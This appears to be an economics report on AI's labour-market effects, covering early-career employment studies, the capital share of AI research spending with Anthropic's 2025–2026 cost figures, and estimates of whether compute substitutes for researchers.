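In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) also find no detectable effect on employment across 321 occupations up to 2025. They do find slower wage growth in heavily exposed occupations, mostly among the lowest paid. The end of the post-pandemic labour shortage, which had pushed up low wages, could explain this.

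| Study | Groups compared | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US occupations, ages 22–25 | June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Tucker | US industries by state, ages 22–24 | Mid-2025 | 12% fall in the most exposed |
| Meng and Chen | US industries, young against older | End of 2025 | 16% relative fall, as after past recessions |
| Edlich and Slok | US occupations, workers in general | 2025 | No detectable employment effect |
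| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and workplaces against others | December 2024 | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours |

Age explains much of the difference between the American results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11 per cent fall in their exposed employment lowers total employment by about 0.6 per cent at most. A study of all workers could easily miss a fall that small, and studies of layoffs or of people already in work can miss a fall in hiring. There is some evidence of layoffs too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study of unemployment claims, which found tentative signs of higher job loss among exposed graduates.

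Differences in country and time period are less convincing explanations for the Danish result. Danish workers use chatbots about as much as Americans do, and Danish employers can hire and dismiss people almost as cheaply. The Danish data end before AI agents spread, but the ADP gap had already reached 13 points in 2024.

The more important difference is between exposure and adoption. If AI caused the Danish decline in early-career jobs, the decline should be larger at workplaces that adopted it, unless AI also affects those that did not. Such spillovers could occur if, for example, a law firm without AI stopped recruiting trainees because it expected to need fewer, or because it was losing clients to a firm that uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that hiring decisions made in anticipation of AI would bias their estimates towards zero, though several checks suggest that spillovers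 were small. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a milder form of adoption than handing work to an agent.

American evidence on adoption is mixed. Meng and Chen cite one study that links adoption to slower junior hiring and another that links GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The Ramp study of AI spending also found more entry-level staff at the firms that spent the most. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell most in the states that use Claude most, but those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have. In Britain, highly exposed firms have slowed hiring, especially for junior jobs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but this finding again concerns exposure, not adoption.

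### Rival causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several other explanations by adding characteristics of each occupation to the regression. The table covers firms with records since 2018 and compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Characteristic added | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
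| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Controlling for how sensitive occupations are to rates barely changes the gap, which also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on start-ups and other office employers. Higher rates probably contributed to the relative decline in early-career employment but don't account for most of it. Tucker estimates that they could explain up to a quarter.

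**Overhiring.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* puts only about 10 per cent of young graduates in high-tech industries, so these firms alone could hardly explain a decline across office work. But banks and consultancies may also have overhired, which excluding technology firms does not test.

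From 2022, a change to section 174 of the American tax code stopped companies from immediately deducting research costs, including those of software development. This made developers more expensive to employ. But the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and the tax change gave banks no reason to hire fewer clerks. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap has kept widening since.

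**Offshoring and remote work.** Employers who have learned to manage staff remotely may hire abroad or avoid juniors who need supervision in person. A study by Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed its method as closely as possible and still found a link. They attributed the difference in results to different data. They also found the link in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is decent evidence against remote work as the only cause, but it tests offshoring only indirectly, because American payroll records don't show whom a company hires abroad.

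Controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap. One interpretation is that something else hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost during the pandemic. Another is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate the two, but a gap also appears in occupations with few graduates. In the updated *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), Dominski and Lee rank occupations by how much their exposure has risen. Between early 2023 and early 2026, employment of workers under 30 fell by about 12 per cent in the top quarter relative to the bottom quarter. The fall was about 17 per cent for young workers without a bachelor's degree, which a problem specific to graduates would not explain.

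A general hiring slump could also reduce young people's employment more in exposed occupations than in others. American employers have been hiring and dismissing fewer people, which hurts newcomers most. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 people aged 22 to 25. The exposed one requires a degree and hires 40 people of that age a year, while the other hires only 20 because many of its workers started at 18. If all employers cut hiring by a quarter, the exposed occupation loses ten young workers in the first year and the other loses five, even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree, where this difference in starting age is smaller, so a general slump is unlikely to be the full explanation.

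Most of these causes look too small on their own, but several could have acted together. The estimate with all three controls is less than half the original and too imprecise to rule out zero.

### What employment shows about automated tasks

Employment can stay the same while AI takes over a large part of the work. Suppose ten people process 1,000 insurance claims a month and AI automates 40 per cent of their hours. The office now needs six people for the same claims. If faster service brings in more business and claims rise to 1,250 a month, it needs the equivalent of seven and a half people. If checking the AI's output takes the time of another two and a half, the office still employs ten people, and payroll records show no change.

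In the Danish survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8 per cent of users at other workplaces. The lack of an effect on hours and earnings is therefore evidence against large job losses by the end of 2024, but not against automation of tasks.

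A fall in employment doesn't prove that AI has automated anything. An insurer that stops recruiting graduates because it expects AI to do their work in two years hasn't automated anything yet. If its existing staff work longer hours or let claims pile up, the payroll looks the same as if AI had taken over the graduates' work. Augmentation, where AI helps workers produce more, can also reduce employment when customers don't want much more of the product.

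To tell these cases apart, Meng and Chen call for employers' records of hiring, replacement and departures, linked to AI use measured before each decision. For the insurer, that would mean knowing which claims tasks its AI system was already doing when a handler resigned, whether the company filled the vacancy, and how many claims the remaining staff completed.

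## The capital share of AI research spending

The companies that build AI also use it, and they aim to automate AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. If AI systems take over these steps, each new model could help build the next one sooner, and a company's staff might understand less of how it develops its models.

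Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how much research AI does and what effects this has. One is a capital share, calculated for research spending instead of for a whole company or country.

### Compute's share of research costs

The formula is:

capital share of AI research spending = compute costs for research / total research spending

Total research spending includes pay, compute and other costs. If a laboratory spends $60 million on research compute, $30 million on researchers' pay and $10 million on training data from contractors, its capital share is 60 per cent. Chan and colleagues expect this share to rise as AI systems do more of the work people used to do.

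The metric avoids some problems with the labour share of value added. Compute counts as capital whether the laboratory rents or owns its chips. The denominator contains only costs, so profits on sales to customers don't affect the result.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly feasible. Companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of research would make laboratories easier to compare. The figure would reveal the basic structure of a laboratory's spending but not its techniques, so they consider it only moderately sensitive. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published industry-wide totals.

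The cost of compute depends on how a laboratory obtains it, which complicates the seemingly straightforward task of separating compute from pay. Suppose a laboratory's researchers cost $10 million a year and use 1,000 of the $30,000 AI chips from the earlier example. If the laboratory rents the chips at the break-even price of $16,400 each a year, its capital share is 62 per cent. If it owns them and spreads the purchase price evenly over five years, each chip costs $6,000 a year and the share is 38 per cent. A fair comparison between laboratories must value all their chips in the same way.

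The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Chan and colleagues list larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, and waste. Waste is a realistic concern because companies can easily buy more AI than they can use well. Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months, according to R&D World, and now limits spending to $1,500 per employee per month. One of its senior executives questioned whether the extra use was producing features that customers valued.

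Automating work other than the researchers' can also raise the capital share. If the laboratory replaces the contractors' $10 million of training data with AI-generated data that costs $2 million in compute, its capital share rises from 60 to 67 per cent, even though only the contractors' work has been automated.

Rising pay for researchers can keep the capital share flat even as AI automates more of their work. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more productive. Suppose the laboratory doubles its compute spending to $120 million, and competition for researchers raises their total pay from $30 million to $70 million. If other costs don't change, the capital share is still 60 per cent, even if all the additional compute runs AI agents that do research.

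### Why research compute is ambiguous

Spending on research compute covers experiments and training runs, which researchers would need even if they did all the thinking themselves. It also covers internal inference, which means running finished models to write code, plan experiments or analyse results for the laboratory's own staff. Only internal inference can take over researchers' work, but the capital share combines it with all other capital spending.

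Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on its researchers. It then spends another $60 million on compute, either for a larger training run or for AI research agents.

| Research spending ($ million) | At the start | Larger training run | More research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 55 | 115 | 55 |
| Internal inference | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Researchers' pay | 40 | 40 | 40 |
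| Capital share | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Internal inference as a share of itself plus pay | 11% | 11% | 62% |

The capital share rises to 75 per cent in both cases. The last row distinguishes them by comparing the laboratory's spending on AI agents that do research with its spending on human researchers. It leaves out training and experiments, just as value added leaves out purchased inputs, so it rises only when the laboratory buys more agents.

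A high capital share is normal in AI research and does not by itself show that the research has been automated. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning at the chip maker Nvidia, says compute costs his team far more than its employees do, as R&D World reports. An observatory may likewise spend more on its telescope than on its astronomers without having automated astronomy.

When the capital share starts out high, even complete automation can raise it only slightly. Suppose a researcher spends an hour, at a cost of $200, designing an experiment that uses $1,000 of compute. The capital share is then 83 per cent. If an AI agent can do all of the researcher's work for $10, the share rises by only 17 points, to 100 per cent.

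Internal inference would be 1 per cent of compute in this example, so AI can be doing most of the research even when internal inference is a small part of the compute budget. An analyst who looked only at how the laboratory divided its compute would see the vast majority going to experiments and might conclude that people still ran them.

Falling prices cause the same problem for internal inference as for computers in the wider economy. In the right-hand column of the table, if running agents became 90 per cent cheaper and the laboratory ran just as many, internal inference would cost $6.5 million instead of $65 million. Its share of combined spending on internal inference and pay would drop from 62 to 14 per cent, although the agents did the same work. Whether the laboratory would respond by running many more agents depends on how easily agents can replace researchers.

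### Breaking compute down by use

Chan and colleagues propose a separate metric that would help to resolve the ambiguity. It divides a laboratory's computing operations, rather than its spending, among these uses:

| Use of compute | What it does | Relation to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, mid-training and post-training | Builds and refines models | Needed whoever does the research |
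| Experiments and evaluation | Tests ideas and models | Needed whoever does the research |
| Internal inference | Runs coding and research agents for staff | May replace or help researchers |
| External deployment | Serves customers | Not research |

Counting operations avoids some of the distortion from prices. If a shortage doubles the rent on chips, a laboratory's compute bill doubles but the number of operations stays the same. More efficient models can still distort the count. If a new model does the same work with half the operations, internal inference appears to shrink.

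Chan and colleagues consider the breakdown moderately to highly feasible because laboratories already monitor compute closely and reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. The main difficulty is categorizing each job. They suggest using one automatic classifier for jobs on the computing clusters and another for the records of internal chats and agents.

Some computing jobs are hard to classify as training or inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Much of the compute goes into running the model, which looks like inference, but the purpose is to train it. A laboratory that counted these attempts as internal inference would greatly overstate how much research its agents do. Generating synthetic training data is also inference, but it may replace the work of contractors rather than researchers.

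Internal inference also includes AI use by lawyers and salespeople, which an analyst should exclude when measuring research. AI systems that monitor other agents are also difficult to classify. If a laboratory spends $10 million on research agents and $5 million on AI that checks their work, the $5 million is a cost of automation and does not measure additional research. Laboratories could classify these uses differently, so Chan and colleagues warn that the laboratories' figures may not be comparable.

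Internal inference will grow with the company even if each researcher delegates no more work than before. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing it with the compute that serves customers. If a laboratory and its customer base both double, both kinds of inference should roughly double, so the ratio stays about the same. If internal inference rises from a tenth to a third of customer inference, staff are probably using AI more heavily. The ratio would also rise if customers left for a competitor, so an analyst should check both amounts too.

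Outsiders can estimate parts of the breakdown from public spending figures. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. This helps explain why a laboratory's capital share can be high without much automation. But spending figures don't show whether people or AI systems designed the experiments, and Chan and colleagues note that such estimates leave out the finer details of compute use.

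A full breakdown of this spending would reveal laboratories' resources and how productively they use them, so Chan and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive. In 2024, many laboratories stopped publishing even the amount of compute they used for pre-training.

Laboratories could also misreport their figures. Chan and colleagues worry that laboratories might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Laboratories also have an incentive to overstate it to investors, because a laboratory looks more valuable if its AI seems about to speed up its own research. Independent auditors could check the categories against a sample of actual jobs.

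### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October to sell shares to the public.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $0.693 billion in the first half of 2026. Its total operating costs were the sum of the two, $16.979 billion. The same calculation gives about $3.3 billion for the first half of 2025.

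| Period | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | All operating costs ($ billion) | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 71% |
| First half of 2026 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 53% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.9 | 17.5 | 56% |

The amended November filing provides a check on the compute figure for the first half of 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter. That leaves $8.945 billion for the first half, which matches the earlier figure.

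Compute's share of Anthropic's costs therefore fell by 18 percentage points in a year, while the company's staff handed more work to AI. According to PitchBook's investment note *Anthropic* (2026), more than 80 per cent of the company's production code is merged through Claude. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Code volume is a poor measure of useful output, but a rise this large makes it unlikely that Anthropic's use of AI fell.

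Anthropic also expects AI to speed up its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Chan and colleagues describe the company's threshold for automated research as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. These statements describe expected results, so they don't establish how much of the current work AI does.

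The figures cover the whole company, so the fall in compute's share is not evidence against automation. They include the costs of research, but also of serving customers and running the business, both of which grew enormously. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.0 billion on compute and had revenue of $1.4 billion. A year later, it spent $9.9 billion and had revenue of $17.0 billion. Compute spending fell from about $1.48 to $0.58 per dollar of revenue.

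An invented laboratory shows how the company-wide share can fall while the research share rises:

| Costs ($ million) | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 50 | 150 |
| Research pay and other research costs | 25 | 50 |
| Compute for customers | 15 | 150 |
| Sales, support and administration | 5 | 200 |
| Compute's share of all costs | 68% | 55% |
| Capital share of research spending | 67% | 75% |

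Research became more compute-intensive in the second year, but new sales and support costs lowered compute's share of total spending.

Anthropic sells some of its AI through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the way it accounts for their cut can change compute's share of its recorded costs. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through these companies as revenue and records the companies' cut as a sales and marketing cost. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $40 on compute and $20 on everything else. Compute is then 50 per cent of Anthropic's recorded costs. If Anthropic counted only the $80 it receives as revenue, the cloud company's $20 would not be recorded as a cost, and compute would be 67 per cent. American accounting rules permit both methods,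 so two laboratories' compute shares could differ for this reason alone.

Donations also distort the figures for the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding these charges raises compute's share of costs from 56 to 64 per cent. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, which also excludes stock pay. On that basis, costs were about $14.4 billion and compute's share was 68 per cent.

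The adjusted figures imply that stock pay was at most about $1.1 billion in that quarter. Stock pay is a labour cost and belongs in the total, so the best figure is 64 per cent, which excludes only the donation charges.

Compute's share also rose from 53 per cent in the first half of 2026 to 56 per cent in the third quarter, but higher prices could account for the increase. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, the same capacity would have cost $2.5 billion less at long-term prices, and compute's share would have been 49 per cent.

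Lower compute prices could reduce compute's share of research spending in future. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. According to Nolan, the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it dedicated to its own use. If compute's share falls after this capacity opens, that would not mean people were doing more of the research.

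Anthropic's company-wide totals are consistent with a wide range of capital shares for its research. Assuming researchers' pay and other non-compute research costs were $2 billion in the first half of 2026, the capital share was 53 per cent if a quarter of the company's compute went to research, and 77 per cent if three-quarters did. A more precise estimate would need Anthropic's research compute, with internal inference listed separately, and the full cost of its researchers, including stock compensation.

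If Anthropic goes public, the new US accounting rule should eventually require it to disclose how much it spends on staff, but not how it divides its compute between running agents and training models.

### Following compute back to its suppliers

A laboratory that replaced all its researchers with AI would still depend on people who design chips, build data centres and maintain power stations. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies growth under advanced AI, proposed a network-adjusted capital share in 2026 to account for their work. Chan and colleagues describe it as a measure of how far a process such as AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

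Suppose compute is 70 per cent of a laboratory's research costs and researchers' pay is the other 30 per cent. If 40 cents of each dollar spent on compute end up as wages at the cloud company or its suppliers, 60 cents do not. The adjusted capital share is:

70% × (1 − 40%) = 42%

Of the other 58 per cent, 30 points go to the laboratory's researchers and 28 to workers at its suppliers. If AI replaced all the researchers, the ordinary capital share would rise to 100 per cent, but the adjusted share only to 60 per cent.

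The adjusted share can also change when the laboratory does nothing differently. If chip makers automate their factories, less of each dollar spent on compute goes to wages, so the adjusted share rises. The ordinary share stays the same because it counts all spending on compute as capital.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains why the supply chain matters for the whole economy. If machines could do all production, including making more machines, economic growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall. Automating AI research alone would not be enough, because new models would still run on chips that people helped to make.

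### The input-output formula

Economists can trace wages through a supply chain with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. For any product, the calculation is:

total wage share = direct wage share + Σ (share of price spent on each input × total wage share of that input)

The adjusted capital share is 1 minus the total wage share. The formula refers to itself because suppliers buy from one another. A cloud company needs chips, and a chip maker needs cloud computing to design them, so an analyst has to solve for all the wage shares at once. With many industries, the solution in matrix form is:

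total wage shares = (I − A)⁻¹ × direct wage shares

Each row of the matrix A lists how much an industry spends on each input per dollar of sales, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the wages paid by suppliers, by their suppliers, and so on up the supply chain.

A small example shows where the 40 cents could come from:

| Where each dollar goes | Cloud company | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|
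| Its own staff | 16 cents | 40 cents |
| Chips | 50 cents | – |
| Compute | – | 20 cents |
| Its owners | 34 cents | 40 cents |

Call the total wage share of compute *x* and that of chips *y*. Then:

x = 0.16 + 0.50y

y = 0.40 + 0.20x

The solution is *x* = 0.40 and *y* = 0.48. Of each dollar the laboratory spends on compute, 16 cents go directly to the cloud company's staff as wages and 24 cents become wages through the company's chip purchases. If the chip maker automated half of its payroll and kept the saving as profit, *x* would fall to 0.29 and the laboratory's adjusted capital share would rise from 42 to 50 per cent.

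*AI industrial takeoff*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, also uses American input-output tables, but to calculate how fast the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself if machines had already replaced human labour. The network-adjusted share can help show how far the economy is from meeting that condition.

### Limits of the network-adjusted share

Ordinary input-output tables leave out much of the labour behind compute because they treat a cloud company's chips and buildings as investment, not as purchased inputs. If an analyst ignored the chips in the example, the only labour counted behind compute would be the cloud company's own wages, and the adjusted capital share would rise from 42 to 59 per cent. To include the chips, an analyst has to spread their cost over the years they last and add that annual cost to the table.

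Growth makes it harder to count the wages behind today's compute. Some were paid years ago to people who built the equipment, possibly with less automated methods. A fast-growing supplier also employs people to build capacity that it will use later. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to measure the labour that went into the existing equipment or the labour needed to replace it now.

The available data are also too coarse, because AI chips share a category with other chips that may require very different amounts of labour. Many suppliers are abroad, so an analyst would need tables that cover several countries. A calculation that used only American data would omit the wages of foreign factory workers and treat imported equipment as if it required no labour.

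Higher profits can raise the adjusted capital share without any automation. In the original example, a laboratory with $100 million of research costs pays $70 million for compute, of which $28 million ends up as wages. Suppose a chip shortage raises the price of the same compute to $98 million, and the whole increase goes to the chip maker's owners. Total wages, including those of the laboratory's researchers, are still $58 million, but research now costs $128 million. The adjusted capital share rises from 42 to 55 per cent, even though the same people are doing the same work.

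This makes values between zero and 100 per cent hard to interpret. The adjusted share would reach 100 per cent only if nobody in the supply chain earned wages, however large the profits were. A share of 55 per cent doesn't mean that AI research could do without 55 per cent of the people it depends on, or that machines do 55 per cent of the tasks.

A very high capital share can also hide a bottleneck. If wages made up only 1 per cent of costs throughout the supply chain, the adjusted capital share would be 99 per cent. But that 1 per cent might pay the only engineers who can repair the machines that make advanced chips. Chip production, and eventually AI research, would then depend on a few people whose pay barely affects the share.

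## Estimating whether compute replaces researchers

AI laboratories use more compute per employee than they did ten years ago, and compute has become much cheaper relative to their employees' pay. Laboratories may have bought compute in place of researchers, or needed more of it because larger models require larger experiments. If compute and research labour are substitutes, a laboratory that runs short of chips can compensate with more or better research. If they are complements, extra researchers, including AI systems, will have to wait for experiments to finish.

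### The estimating equation

Suppose a laboratory uses an amount K of compute at a price of r per unit, and H researchers at a wage of w. The usual formula for combining two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, is:

research effort = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ reflects how heavily research depends on compute. The laboratory's costs are lowest when the last dollar it spends on compute adds as much research as the last dollar it spends on researchers. If the dollar spent on compute added more, the laboratory could save money by hiring fewer people and renting more chips. With the formula above, this condition becomes:

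(γ / (1−γ)) × (H/K)^(1/σ) = r/w

Solving for K/H and taking logs gives an equation that economists can estimate:

log(K/H) = constant + σ × log(w/r)

If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the laboratory uses about σ per cent more compute per researcher.

A hypothetical laboratory spends 70 per cent of its research budget on compute and 30 per cent on researchers. The price of compute then halves relative to wages.

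| Elasticity (σ) | Compute per researcher | Compute's share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 62% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 70% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 82% |

If σ is 2 and the price of compute halves, the laboratory uses four times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. The ratio rises from 70:30 to 140:30, so compute becomes 82 per cent of costs.

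Suppose compute's share rises from 70 to 82 per cent while its relative price halves. If σ is 2, cheaper compute explains the whole rise. If σ is 0.5, cheaper compute should have lowered the share to 62 per cent, so something else, such as AI research agents or larger training runs, must account for the other 20 points.

### Whitfill and Wu's data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for AI laboratories, using data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

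| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook's headcounts | Includes sales and operations staff |
| Pay | DeepMind's accounts to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018, otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Much of it is guesswork |
| Price of compute | Rental price per operation of the chips each laboratory probably used | The mix of chips is uncertain |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models | Repeats the previous year's figure if a laboratory released no major model |
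| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Applies a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every laboratory and year |

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so all the labour in their data is human. The compute is what laboratories used for research, such as running experiments. Their elasticity therefore shows whether more thinking, by people or machines, can make up for fewer experiments, not whether AI agents can replace people at designing experiments.

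### Opposite results from two versions

In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A halving of compute's relative price was associated with about six times as much compute per employee.

The alternative version allows for the growth of frontier models. An experiment that was informative for a small model may not be informative for a much larger one, so Whitfill and Wu replace the amount of compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a laboratory could run. This number is research compute divided by training compute. The cost of each experiment depends on the size of the model as well as the price of chips. If chips become half as expensive but training runs grow tenfold, a frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much. The equation becomes:

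log(K/H) = constant + σ × log(w/r) + (1−σ) × log(training compute)

This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

| | Compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
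| Standard error, allowing for uncertain data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Estimate from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Estimate for DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Estimate using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

With the larger standard errors, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the baseline and −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier-scale experiments. The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of version affects the estimate more than the uncertainty within either one.

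The results differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. Spending shifted towards compute over the same period, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes if the input is priced as raw compute, but complements if it is priced as frontier-scale experiments.

Whitfill and Wu point out that the baseline has better data, but that adding training compute should not have changed its estimate if it were correct. This is a good reason to doubt the baseline, but the alternative has a worse problem. In the alternative, research compute is always one-third of training compute, so every laboratory can run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, which helps it to fit 98 per cent of the variation. The estimate of σ depends only on how headcount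 changed with relative prices, not on whether laboratories ran more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason.

### Problems with the estimates

The data contain only 27 observations from four laboratories, and 11 are from DeepMind. Standard errors that group observations by laboratory are unreliable with so few groups. The baseline estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to rule out that compute and researchers are complements.

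Most of the variation comes from trends over time. Chips got cheaper during a decade when investors gave laboratories far more money and larger models turned out to work better. Laboratories would have bought much more compute for those reasons even if the price of compute had stayed the same, but the equation attributes all of the increase to the fall in price.

Laboratories also affect the wages they pay. If a breakthrough makes researchers more productive, laboratories may compete harder for them and buy more compute at the same time. To address this, Whitfill and Wu predict each laboratory's relative wages from local wages for skilled workers, and the results hardly change. Using local wages helps if they are unrelated to the AI boom, but a boom could raise wages in San Francisco and also bring in money for chips.

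Errors in the staff data could bias σ in either direction. For most years without company accounts, Whitfill and Wu estimate pay from salaries, assuming salary is always 40 per cent of total pay. If stock pay has grown faster than salaries, relative wages rose more than they assume, and their baseline estimate of σ is too high. If sales teams have grown faster than research teams, compute per researcher rose more than they assume, and the estimate is too low.

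The assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as final training runs also conflicts with the estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. By that estimate, final training runs used only about 10 per cent of research and development compute, so experiments used about nine times as much. Whitfill replied to a similar criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum that an error by a constant factor would not affect the baseline elasticity. This is correct, but the factor may have changed as laboratories grew.

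Better algorithms also lower the effective price of compute, because the same chip can do more. When Whitfill adjusted the price for this, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the baseline elasticity fell to 0.89. The paper includes the same figure among its robustness checks and describes the results as qualitatively similar, although an elasticity of 0.89 would make compute and researchers complements.

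This adjustment appears to be mistaken, because the formula in Whitfill's comment adjusts the price of compute but not its quantity. An algorithm that doubles what a chip can do halves the effective price of compute and also doubles the effective amount. For example, suppose chips become half as expensive relative to wages, compute per researcher rises sixfold, and algorithms become four times as efficient. The effective price relative to wages then falls by a factor of 8, and effective compute per researcher rises by a factor of 24.

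adjusting only the price: σ = log 6 / log 8 = 0.86

adjusting price and quantity: σ = log 24 / log 8 = 1.53

These round numbers roughly match the two published estimates, so a corrected baseline would probably be about 1.5. At that value, compute and researchers are still substitutes, though weaker ones.

These estimates may not hold once AI systems do most of the research. Cheaper chips make experiments cheaper without lowering human researchers' pay, but they also make AI researchers cheaper to run. The price of experiments relative to research labour could then stay the same, and economists would lose the price changes they need to estimate σ. The equation also treats all labour as identical, but AI researchers may think faster than people or have better ideas.

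### Whether compute limits AI research

The elasticity σ matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, such an explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

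Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that limited compute would stop such an explosion early. Compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other fields of software. This suggests that experiments contribute to progress but can't show that they are indispensable. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they instead use the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which they put at 0.7.

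When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, even unlimited research labour can speed up progress only to a certain point:

maximum speed-up = (1 / compute's share of costs)^(σ / (1−σ))

This is the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, applied to a laboratory.

| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum if compute is 50% of costs | Maximum if compute is 70% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
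| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times | 6 times |

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these limits are too low. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the process, which has no close equivalent in a factory. He considers any maximum below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. His earlier report with Daniel Eth assumed 1, which he now thinks is probably a bit high.

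Davidson's figures assume that compute is half of a laboratory's costs. A laboratory that spends more of its money on compute has less to gain from free researchers. If compute is 70 per cent of costs, an elasticity of 0.83 allows only a sixfold speed-up, which Davidson would reject as too low, and even a tenfold speed-up requires an elasticity of about 0.87.

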